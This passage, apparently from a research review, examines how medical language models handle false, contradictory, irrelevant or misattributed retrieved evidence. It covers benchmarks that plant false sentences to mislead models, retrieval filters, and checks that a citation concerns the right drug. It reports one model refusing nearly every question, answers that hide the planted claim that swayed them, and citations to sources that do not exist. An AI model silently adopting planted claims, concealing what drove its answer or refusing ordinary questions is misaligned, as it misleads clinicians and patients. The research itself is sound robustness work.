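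Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training, resisted false documents much better than the original. The incorrect document changed 31.9% of its correct unaided answers, compared with 58.7% of Llama's. After reading the correct document, it kept 38.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 66.5% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying on their own knowledge than by following misleading text. The rates support this, but the models' unaided answers were right far more often than wrong. For Meditron3-8B, the incorrect documents lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, while the correct ones raised it by only 8.7.

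However, medical training does not reliably protect models against incorrect documents. Given the incorrect document, a Qwen model with similar training scored 41.5%, compared with 54.7% for the version without that training.

Research papers can also contradict each other without either being misinformation. In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines from leaflets published by Australia's drug regulator, and retrieved PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five open models answered using the abstracts most similar to the question, those that contradicted other abstracts most, or those that contradicted them least. The researchers then measured how many words each answer shared with the leaflet.

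They report that contradictory abstracts reduced this overlap by 18.2% on average, but their table of results supports a drop of about 13%. Averaged over the five models, the score falls from 0.131 with the most similar abstracts to 0.114 with the most contradictory. It is already down to 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the drop occurs even when contradiction is low, probably because those abstracts were less relevant to the question. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since "take with food" and "do not take with food" share nearly all their words. The experiment gives some reason to screen abstracts for contradictions, but it does not show that contradictions do much harm by themselves.

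### False advice in discharge notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues planted errors in text from hospitals. Mount Sinai, which led the study, describes three kinds of material in *Can Medical AI Lie*: real discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered summary recommended that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Mount Sinai reports nine models and more than a million prompts. A Lancet commentary, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models.

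Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that language models accepted a false claim in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note, 8.9% when it was in a Reddit post, and about 32% overall. Science-Based Medicine adds that an endorsement from a senior doctor raised the overall rate only to 35%. An appeal to popularity lowered it to about one case in eight.

The Reddit posts and the notes made different claims, so comparing them does not establish that models trust a claim because it is written in the style of a doctor. Science-Based Medicine draws that conclusion and describes the Reddit material as the same claims in casual language. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains that doctors chose 140 rumours from more than 760 real posts but invented the advice in the notes. A model may well have seen a popular rumour debunked during training, but it could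 not have seen newly invented advice debunked. Some of the invented advice was also fairly mild, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test. The doctors' own short cases had a low acceptance rate, although they too were clinical in form.

The 46% is also an average over models of very different quality. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall. Models with medical training did worse than general ones in this study, and one appeared to accept no false claims only because it refused to answer nearly every question.

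### What a source label changes, and newer models

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, added one false sentence supporting a particular wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. To separate the effect of the source from that of the claim, they randomly presented the sentence as a plain statement, as the patient's belief, or as the content of an authoritative document such as a guideline or discharge note. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without the sentence, plain statements led to a wrong answer in 65.2% of cases, authoritative ones in 69.5%, and patients' claims in only 18.5%. Attributing the sentence to an authoritative document therefore added little to its effect, but models were much less likely to accept it when it came from the patient. Discounting patients' claims could itself be dangerous when a patient correctly reports an allergy that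 is missing from the chart.

The kind of error mattered as well. Invented exceptions to a rule, such as a false contraindication, succeeded 64.1% of the time and altered thresholds 60.9%, compared with only 20.9% for irrelevant but striking details. Prescribing depends heavily on thresholds and exceptions, so these are the most dangerous errors for a drug-recommendation system to copy.

MedMisBench covers more recent models than the other tests, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all from early 2026. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the false sentence was present. GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its originally right answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 39.9%, both at a medium reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best accuracy without the false sentence, 83.5% at its high setting, but lost 65.0% of its right answers when it was present.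 More reasoning slightly reduced these losses for GPT-5.4 and Claude and increased them for Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but Gemini's result is a reason not to assume that better general ability has solved the problem.

Models did much better when they also received true information. In a second version of Zhou and colleagues' test, the prompt included a true sentence for the right option and a false one for every other option. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, although 18.7% of the originally right answers still changed. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with HealthContradict's paired documents. Web search also helped. On a set of especially hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its right answers without search and 16.1% with it, but a smaller Gemini model still lost 40.7% with search. Retrieving a second, independent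 source may therefore be more useful than telling a model to be careful with the first, if the model is strong enough to weigh the two sources.

A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the answers and found that 38.2% were wrong because of the false sentence and could cause serious harm. More than four-fifths of the reviewed answers were wrong, a larger share than in the test as a whole. The 38.2% figure shows that these errors can matter clinically, but it does not estimate how often patients would be harmed.

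### Errors that are already in the chart

Errors can occur in real medical records without anyone planting them. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) describes how clinicians can copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. A medication list can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a doctor stops a patient's blood thinner in March, but the next four notes each begin as a copy of the February note. A search for the patient's current drugs will find several notes that list the blood thinner and one that records that it was stopped.

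Evidence on whether a model will repeat such an error is indirect. Omar and colleagues inserted each false recommendation once, so their test does not measure the effect of copying. Sun and colleagues found a preference for repeated answers, which would favour the old list. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence* (2026) uses diagnostic cases, which are closer to clinical practice. It reports that adding repeated evidence, a paraphrase or irrelevant text changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of answers, depending on the model and the addition. Repeating a finding gives a doctor no new information about the patient, so none of those changes was justified, even if some produced a better answer.

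Models may also have trouble detecting outdated entries. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested whether models could find mistakes in clinical notes. The models reliably spotted mistakes contained in a single sentence but often missed those that required connecting several sentences, such as a treatment plan that conflicted with earlier test results. An outdated medication list is a mistake of the second kind, because every line may show a normal drug at a normal dose, and a model can find the error only by comparing the list with the note that stopped the drug.

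AI can also add errors to the chart. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a recorded consultation. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when staff were still trying to arrange it. Another omitted the patient's allergy status, although the doctor had asked about it and was prescribing a drug. A third listed examination findings, although the consultation was a telephone call. A model that later retrieves such a note has no access to the conversation, and software that compares prescriptions with recorded allergies cannot catch a conflict with an allergy that was never recorded.

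### Deference or obedience

One objection to several of these results is that the model was told to use the supplied text, so it may simply have been doing what it was asked when it repeated a false document. HealthContradict's prompts call for an answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", and Javadi and colleagues told their models to use only the retrieved abstracts. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, found that models can comply with illogical medical requests even when they know enough to recognise that the requests are illogical.

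The objection is a serious one for HealthContradict, but the scores do not fit a model that always obeyed the instruction. Such a model would score close to zero when the document was wrong, whereas GPT-4o scored 64.5%, so it often gave the right answer despite the instruction. The experiment still cannot separate the errors GPT-4o made by obeying the instruction from those it made because the document persuaded it.

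MedCounterFact is a less clear case. Its prompts did not forbid the models from using their own knowledge, and the models could always answer "Uncertain". But the questions began with words such as "Given these studies", which a careful reader could take as a request to report what the studies found.

Instruction-following cannot explain the results for discharge notes, because Omar and colleagues explicitly asked the models to look for false medical information. Some models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize that the advice was wrong. MedMisBench largely rules out that explanation by counting only questions that the model had first answered correctly. It also tested a prompt warning that the added context might be false, outdated or misleading. If instruction-following were the only reason the models relied on the text, the warning should have removed most of the effect, but it reduced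 the share of correct answers that became wrong by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

Jeripity Venkata's instruction to the models to use their own knowledge had been far more effective with GPT-5.5 and Claude than the MedMisBench warning, which only cast doubt on the added text. Jeripity Venkata's questions were also about general knowledge rather than medical problems. A model that has memorised a film's director has a firm answer to return to, but one that has worked out a diagnosis from several clues may revise its reasoning when a false clue appears, even after a warning.

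Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether models need any evidence to change their answers. Using 8,627 MedMisBench questions, they compared a fabricated medical claim with a bare statement that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare statement. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 43% and 62%. This looks more like deferring to a supposed answer key than being persuaded by evidence. But the bare statement raised GPT-5.4's choice of the false option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority and by only 4 when it came from a patient. The models were evidently responding to who seemed to be speaking, not just following any sentence in the prompt.

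The remedy depends on the cause. If a system copies errors because of instructions in its prompt, the developer can rewrite the prompt. If a false but plausible passage changes the model's clinical reasoning, a new instruction won't fix much of the problem, and the system needs another source or an independent check.

### Should a clinical model challenge its sources?

Developers usually want a medical model to be faithful to its sources, with good reason. A summary of trials is useless if the model has changed the results to fit what it learned in training, and the reader cannot easily tell. Some valid medical findings also seem absurd. The prompt that generated MedCounterFact's poisons gave arsenic as an example, yet arsenic trioxide is a standard treatment for one form of leukaemia. Mo and colleagues reduced this problem by adding "toxic dose" to the names of substances with life-threatening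 overdoses, but a model used in a hospital will not have such labels.

A model that often overrides retrieved text may also override new guidance because it conflicts with old training data. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) distinguishes several forms of this error. A model may repeat a recommendation that an update has replaced, or blend the old and new versions into advice that matches neither. It may also give the new recommendation without a condition that determines which patients it applies to.

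Being faithful to a source does not protect a patient when the source is wrong. Zhang and colleagues design for users who may supply incorrect information and cannot judge whether a retrieved document is accurate. They want a model that makes good use of correct text and resists incorrect text. Mo and colleagues point out that a healthcare provider would question a trial reporting benefits from heroin. They object that current models appear to have no boundary between claims to accept and claims to question, and they think creating one will require changes to training. They accept that the right boundary is unclear, and they do not argue that models should challenge every surprising claim.

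Part of the dispute comes from confusing what the trials found with what a patient should take. The first question requires a faithful report, even of bad trials, while the second requires judging whether to believe them. These requirements conflict mainly when the model has to give a single label, as it did in most of these tests. In prose, it can report that a trial favoured cocaine and add that the result is not credible. A prescribing system could similarly give the retrieved dose and state that it exceeds the usual maximum.

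This only works if the model mentions the conflict, and often it does not. On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4's visible answers omitted the fabricated claim 52% of the time and the bare statement 87% of the time. Of the answers that omitted the bare statement, 61% had adopted the false option. The reasoning that models write before answering omitted the added sentence less often, in 2% to 19% of cases across the three models tested. When a second model read an open model's full reasoning, with guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From the visible answers alone, it caught at most 32%. The companies that make the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so a hospital using one of them would have to rely on the visible answers.

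## Irrelevant passages, and filtering them before the model answers

Most of the tests described so far give the model a false document, but searches also return a lot of text that is true but irrelevant to the question. When Kim and colleagues asked their system whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used some of that material in its answer.

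Searches return irrelevant passages because they rank passages by similarity to the question, not usefulness. *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs! Self-Explaining Contrastive Evidence Re-ranking* (2025) gives the example "Is lemon effective for curing cancer?", for which a search may favour passages that mention lemon and cancer, including misinformation, and miss the clinical evidence. *Talk Before You Retrieve* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about controlling mosquito populations that brought back passages on climate and temperature. Diagnosis is harder still because the question lists symptoms without naming the disease the search needs to find.

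### How a useless passage changes an answer

Some irrelevant passages do much more damage than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured the difference in seven open models, using general-knowledge questions. They gave a model a question $q$ and one irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model answers anyway:

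$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-\Pr[\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p]$$

They then placed an irrelevant passage beside one that contained the right answer. Passages with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Those above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points.

Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". It was given a passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a distracting passage that mentioned a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The same passage had a distracting effect of only 0.04 on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Medical texts often name a treatment to advise against it, so a small model could make a similar mistake with a guideline.

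Better search does not stop irrelevant passages from distracting the model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results, made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting. A reranker may still be worth using, since it also moves relevant passages up.

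The damage can also be mild or absent. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant that runs on the user's device. For a question about convulsions, the assistant retrieved text on diabetes, but the model did not repeat it. For questions about blood pressure and when to start antenatal care, the retrieved passages were related, but the model answered less directly than it had without retrieval.

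### What experts found in a typical medical system

Kim and colleagues measured how often these problems occur in a standard medical retrieval system, which they call conventional RAG. The December 2026 version of their study uses 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 responses. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers. Those who judged the answers did not know which model wrote them or whether it used retrieval.

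The relevance judgments use 1,924 "must-have statements", each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. Clinicians had already marked these for the patient questions, and GPT-4o extracted them from expert explanations for the exam questions. A passage counts as relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one statement.

By this standard, only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, an average of three or four per prompt. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 was relevant. The search did better on patient questions (28.1% relevant) than on exam questions (15.5%). Together, the retrieved passages covered just 40.7% of the must-have statements.

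The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. Of the retrieved passages they cited, 41.3% were relevant for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama about a quarter. More than a third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage at all. The researchers checked a sample of these references by hand and could not verify the existence of 77.2% of them.

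Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Completeness fell most for Llama, whose answers covered 5.3 points less of the must-have information, compared with 0.3 points less for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's six-point fall in factuality is only 12 answers out of 200, and the reviewers' agreement on factuality was only moderate. The results are therefore better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did much harm.

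With retrieval, the models left out some facts that they had stated without it. When none of the 16 retrieved passages contained evidence for a must-have fact, Llama's completeness score was 46.7% without retrieval and 39.4% with it. This over-reliance is hard to detect because every sentence in the answer may be true. When the passages did contain the evidence and Llama cited it, retrieval raised completeness from 51.9% to 57.1%. That gain is harder to interpret because a model that includes a fact is also more likely to cite the passage containing it.

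Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also more often false. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The difference was smaller for GPT-4o (97.1% against 95.2%). In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study of how the body processes the drug that used a 400 mg dose but did not examine its safety.

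Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) also found that retrieval had small effects in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, which tested five open models on ten sets of biomedical questions. On open-ended questions, the most helpful collection, PubMed, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score for word overlap with the reference answers from 13.06 to 14.24. Most of that gain came from one set of questions that experts based on PubMed articles. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' limited ability to use evidence. The expert judgments suggest that the search is at least as large an obstacle, because evidence for more than half of the necessary facts never reached the model.

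### Rewriting the search and filtering its results

Kim and colleagues tried to correct both faults with a system they call enhanced RAG. To improve the search, the model first answers the question without retrieval, reasoning step by step. The system removes the references from this draft and searches with the rest, called the rationale, instead of the original question. The rationale often names diseases that the question only describes, so the search can find passages about them. The model then writes its final answer from the original question and the new passages.

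This method, called query reformulation, depends on a good first guess. In one child's case, the rationale favoured parvovirus B19, a viral infection, so the search missed the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne bacterial infection the child actually had.

To remove useless passages, the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 question-passage pairs that the experts had labelled. Given a question and one passage, this evidence filter outputs "Yes" if the passage contains supporting evidence and "No" otherwise. The system applies the filter to the top 256 passages and gives the model the highest-ranked ones it accepts, up to 32 in the main tests. If the filter accepts none, the model answers without any passages. The extra draft and the 256 judgments make each answer slower and more expensive.

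The researchers scored the filter with a measure called $F_1$. It combines precision $P$, the share of the kept passages that are relevant, with recall $R$, the share of the relevant passages that the filter keeps:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The trained filter scored 0.62, while GPT-4o, given the same task without training, scored 0.44. Keeping every passage would give a precision of 0.218 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.36. The expert labels clearly helped, but the filter still keeps many irrelevant passages and discards many relevant ones.

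### Results on new questions and patient records

The researchers tested the system on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks that they had not used to develop it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Enhanced RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 |
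| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 |

Enhanced RAG beat conventional RAG for all nine models, but its advantage over no retrieval generally shrank as the models got stronger. The two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did slightly better without retrieval than with enhanced RAG. For GPT-5.4, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of enhanced RAG ran from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so it may make no real difference. The harm from conventional RAG was clearer, and it was greater on 1,278 published clinical cases from the JAMA journals, where GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with conventional RAG and 84.4% with enhanced RAG.

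On these questions, filtering out bad passages helped less than reformulating the query to find better ones, particularly for the larger model. The filter alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 56.0% with conventional RAG to 57.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 66.7% to 67.0%. Query reformulation alone raised them to 58.7% and 68.4%.

Kim and colleagues also tested the two Llama models on 2,019 dermatology consultations from the Yale New Haven Health System. They gave each model the notes up to the doctor's assessment and had it rank the possible diagnoses. With enhanced RAG, Llama-3.1-8B's top-ranked diagnosis matched a documented one in 54.7% of cases, 10.5 points more than without retrieval. Conventional RAG alone raised accuracy by 8.2 points, so the two extra steps added only 2.3 points. Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.3 points from enhanced RAG and almost nothing from conventional RAG. Kim and colleagues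 did not run the two strongest models on these consultations.

Two dermatology residents reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's lists for 40 of the patients without knowing which method had produced them, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements. The top three diagnoses included at least one appropriate choice in 85.0% of cases with enhanced RAG, 75.0% with conventional RAG and 72.5% without retrieval. With only 40 patients, differences of this size could be due to chance. Each method missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases.

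The researchers think a likely reason for the missing gains is that the strongest models already know most of what common medical collections contain, so retrieval adds little useful information and some distraction. The tests rarely required the information that retrieval is mainly meant to supply, such as a newly revised guideline or a hospital's own protocol. Retrieval may therefore still be useful for strong models, but the results are a reason not to assume that it helps. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing every system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, search program, collection or intended use changes.

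### Other checks before the answer

Dong and colleagues' system, Discuss-RAG, also tries to improve the search before judging its results. It prompts GPT-3.5 to act as several medical specialists, who discuss what background knowledge the question requires but are not allowed to answer it. Another copy of the model summarises the discussion after each round. A verifier agent then checks that the final summary is consistent and sufficient, and the system searches with the summary and the question together. A separate decision-maker agent judges the retrieved passages. If it rejects them, the system instead prompts the model to reason step by step.

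Compared with ordinary RAG, Discuss-RAG raised accuracy from 58.6% to 75.3% on BioASQ and from 35.6% to 47.8% on PubMedQA, two sets of biomedical research questions. On two sets of exam-style questions, accuracy rose by 4.4 and 5.7 points. Dong and colleagues did not test the discussion and the decision-maker separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also gave no score for GPT-3.5 without retrieval. Some of the improvement may have come from rejecting unhelpful textbook passages and letting the model answer from memory.

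In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a small evaluator model scores each retrieved document's relevance to the question. If at least one score is above an upper threshold, the system splits the documents into short strips, discards the irrelevant ones and joins the rest. If every score is below a lower threshold, it discards all the documents and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the documents and the web. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the thresholds for one general-knowledge test as 0.59 and −0.99, on a scale from −1 to 1. At these settings, the system discards all the documents only when every score is within 0.01 of the minimum.

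A medical version would need its own thresholds and safer sources to search. Incorrect web pages misled every model in the HealthContradict table, so searching the open web instead of a curated collection could replace useless text with false information. Splitting documents into strips is also risky in prescribing, because it could separate a dose from the sentence that restricts it to patients with healthy kidneys.

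Developers can instead leave the passages in place and train the model not to be misled by them. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions accompanied by highly distracting passages. When the passages in a test prompt did not contain the answer, the model's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. The gain again came with a slight loss when the passages did contain the answer, with accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training.

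The easiest safeguard to add is a prompt that demands a citation for every claim. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, tested one on six open models with 500 exam questions. They judged it the strongest safeguard among the prompts they tried, but their measurements give that judgment only limited support. For Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, 87% to 88% of the sentences still counted as unsupported by the retrieved text, and some models cited sources that did not exist. Many of the sentences counted as unsupported may still have been true, because the support metric compares short strings of characters, and a correct paraphrase or a valid step of reasoning can fail it.

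Such a prompt also does not remove the irrelevant passages, and it may encourage the model to cite them. Kim and colleagues instructed their models to provide supporting references, and more than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were irrelevant. Even with enhanced RAG, 36.3% of the cited passages in a sample of the JAMA cases were irrelevant.

### Right answers without retrieved evidence

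A model can answer correctly from memory, so higher accuracy does not establish that a system is using better evidence. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) separates accuracy from use of evidence by recording whether the retrieved text contained the answer and whether another model judged the response faithful to that text. Its main example uses 59 questions about US preventive care guidelines. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of them (42) correctly, although the search had found the answer to only 57.6% (34), so at least eight of the right answers had no support in the retrieved passages.

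Sivakumar and colleagues report a larger figure, classifying 20 of the 59 responses (33.9%) as "lucky guesses". These are responses that the judging model scored highly for faithfulness even though the search had missed the answer. The classification does not check whether a response was correct, so some of the 20 may have been wrong. The figure is more informative about the judge, which in 20 of the 25 cases where the search failed rated the response as faithful to passages that did not contain the answer. Software decided what the passages contained by comparing words and meaning, and it may have missed some evidence that was worded differently.

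A correct answer from the model's memory does not harm the patient, but the citation attached to it gives false reassurance. The same system could fail on a question about a guideline that changed after the model was trained, and its accuracy on older questions would not reveal this weakness.

### What a relevance filter misses

A relevance filter can keep a false passage, such as the misprinted paracetamol entry in the invented example of the woman with knee pain. That entry would count as relevant even under the experts' definition, because a passage needs to support only one necessary fact, even if it is wrong about another.

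Screening for disagreement between sources could catch some of these errors. Javadi and colleagues pair sentences of similar meaning from two abstracts and use a classifier to estimate the probability that they contradict each other. A high probability can flag a conflict but does not show which source is right. The method also cannot detect an error that no other document in the collection contradicts.

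A true and relevant passage can still be unsuitable for the patient. A trial of ibuprofen for knee osteoarthritis directly addresses the woman's question, but if the trial excluded people with kidney disease, its results may not apply to her. To detect this mismatch, a filter would have to compare the trial's entry criteria with her medical history. Kim and colleagues trained their filter only to recognise whether a passage contains supporting evidence.

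## Real evidence applied to the wrong drug or the wrong question

A model can also take a sound trial of one drug and present the result as evidence about another. In an invented example, a doctor asks whether X, a newly approved drug, keeps patients with heart failure out of hospital. The collection holds little about X, so the search returns a trial of Y, an older drug of the same class. In that trial, 12% of the patients taking Y went into hospital within a year, compared with 16% of those taking a placebo. The model cites the trial and answers that X "lowered hospital admissions from 16% to 12%", which repeats the figures accurately but attributes them to the wrong drug.

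*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) measured how often 13 models make this error, an entity-attribution failure. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the reader and does not imply that the model intends to mislead.

### Why the usual checks pass it

If an answer about one drug cites hospital admission figures from a trial of another, a hallucination check passes the figures because they have a source, and a citation check passes the trial because it exists. According to Caruzzo and colleagues, such an answer can contain no hallucinations, cite only real documents and still score close to perfect for faithfulness, even though a faithfulness check should detect that the passage is about the wrong drug.

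The drug's name can easily drop out of the comparison between claim and passage. If the answer names X once and then says "it", the claim being checked may read "the drug lowered admissions from 16% to 12%". Indexing may also have separated the trial's results from its title, so that the passage refers only to "the treatment group". The claim and the passage then match in every detail, even if the trial tested a different drug.

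Strictly comparing a claim with its cited source can catch this error. *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower currents.

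Benchmarks can penalise answers that cite real evidence about the wrong drug or question if they record where the right answer came from. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 3,772 drug-information items that scores an answer's faithfulness and how well its sources match the source of the reference answer. Citing a record about the wrong drug should lower the source score. A hospital system cannot use this method on a doctor's new question because it has no reference answer to compare with.

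Other safeguards against bad retrieved text also work poorly here. A relevance filter may keep the trial of Y because it concerns the right disease and a similar drug. Retrieving a second source helped models resist false statements in MedMisBench, but a second paper about Y would only confirm the figures. A warning that the documents may contain errors is no more useful, because these documents are accurate.

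### Results under test conditions

The *Deceptive Grounding* benchmark varies several features of the test separately and in combination (a factorial design), so researchers can tell which ones cause errors. Under the hardest conditions, the 13 models misattributed evidence at rates from 8% to 87%. Caruzzo and colleagues designed those conditions to provoke the error, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting errors in daily use. The tenfold difference suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

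Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached rates as high as 86.7%, the top of the range, and Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the failure worse. In HealthContradict, however, Meditron3-8B resisted false web pages better than the general model it came from. The two results may be compatible, because medical training can help a model reject a false claim if it has learned the right answer, but gives it no knowledge of a drug approved later. It is less clear why such training would increase misattribution. One possibility is that models trained on exam questions, which always have an answer, become less likely to report that the evidence is missing.

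To find the mechanism, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, which in the example would mean deleting the results for Y. Entity-attribution failure disappeared, and all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which the model made up its evidence. They describe the two failures as different responses to the same trigger. A model without evidence about X will probably use the result for Y if the documents contain it, and invent a result if they do not.

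Invented answers can contain facts about other drugs. Many drug names indicate the drug's class, such as the ending "-olol" for beta blockers, and a model can use this to guess what an unfamiliar drug does. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examined 70 cases in which models had treated a fictitious drug as real. About 79% of the responses contained information traceable to real drugs, and in 31% every claim was. Most responses that accepted a made-up drug expressed no uncertainty. The information about real drugs comes from the model's parametric knowledge, so there is no retrieved document to check.

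### How often it happens in a deployed system

Caruzzo and colleagues also tested 740 drug-disease pairs on a RAG system already in use. It misattributed evidence for 7.8% of them, or about 58 pairs. The rate was higher for recently approved drugs, at 13.6%.

A new drug has fewer published trials, so the closest passages are more likely to concern a related drug. The model may also have too little information about the new drug to detect the mismatch. Either could explain the higher rate, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell which matters more. Doctors probably have more reason to look up a new drug than one they have prescribed for years, so the system may do worst on the questions where they need it most.

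The 7.8% is a share of drug-disease pairs, and doctors do not ask about every pair equally often. They will see the error less often than this figure suggests if they mostly ask about common drugs, and more often if they mostly ask about new ones. The result also applies to only one system, and the wide range among the 13 models suggests that another system would have a different rate.

### Checking which drug the evidence concerns

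The proposed remedy, entity-attribution verification, checks whether the cited evidence applies to the drug or disease in the question. Caruzzo and colleagues report that no existing evaluation framework does this.

For the question about X, such a check would have to identify the drug and disease the doctor asked about, find the passage behind each cited claim in the answer, and establish which drug produced the result in that passage. The last step may require the title or methods of the full paper, because a results paragraph may not name the drug. If the drug is not X, the check would flag the claim.

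A check that only searches the passage for X's name can miss errors, because a paper about Y may mention X in its introduction, and a trial that compares the two contains both names. The check must also match each figure to the right group of patients. It needs a list of synonyms too, or it could flag a trial of Tylenol in an answer about acetaminophen, which is the same drug.

Caruzzo and colleagues report that the check had a precision of 97.0% (the share of flagged answers that had the fault) and a recall of 98.7% (the share of answers with the fault that it flagged). They compared the check with human judgments and adjusted the results by inverse probability weighting, a correction needed when reviewers examine some kinds of answer more often than others.

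Suppose a check flags 100 of 1,000 answers. Reviewers examine all 100 and confirm 97, but they examine only 90 of the other 900 and find one missed error. Each unflagged answer had a one-in-ten chance of review, so that error counts as ten. The estimated recall is $97/(97+10)$, or 91%, whereas a simple count of the reviewed answers would give $97/98$, or 99%. Weighting the missed error this way corrects the bias, but a few such errors can then change the estimate considerably.

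If the reported figures held for the 740 pairs, the check would catch about 57 of the 58 errors and raise about two false alarms. But precision depends on how common the error is. A check that achieved the same figures on a test where half the answers had the error would flag about 3% of the sound answers. At the 7.8% error rate of the 740 pairs, it would raise about 21 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 73%. A hospital should therefore measure precision on its own questions, where misattribution may be even rarer.

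### What happens after a mismatch

High precision and recall do not show that the doctor gets a correct answer. After the check flags the claim about X, the system could refuse to answer, search again, or keep the trial and state that it tested Y. If no trial of X exists, the most useful answer would report that and then describe the result for Y. Doctors sometimes reason from one drug to another in the same class, so the trial may be worth reading as long as the answer identifies Y as the drug tested. A refusal would avoid the error but withhold that information.

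The ablation suggests that if the system only deletes the trial and asks again, the model may invent a result because it has none to use. The system would at least need to tell the model that it has no evidence about X and let it give that as its answer.

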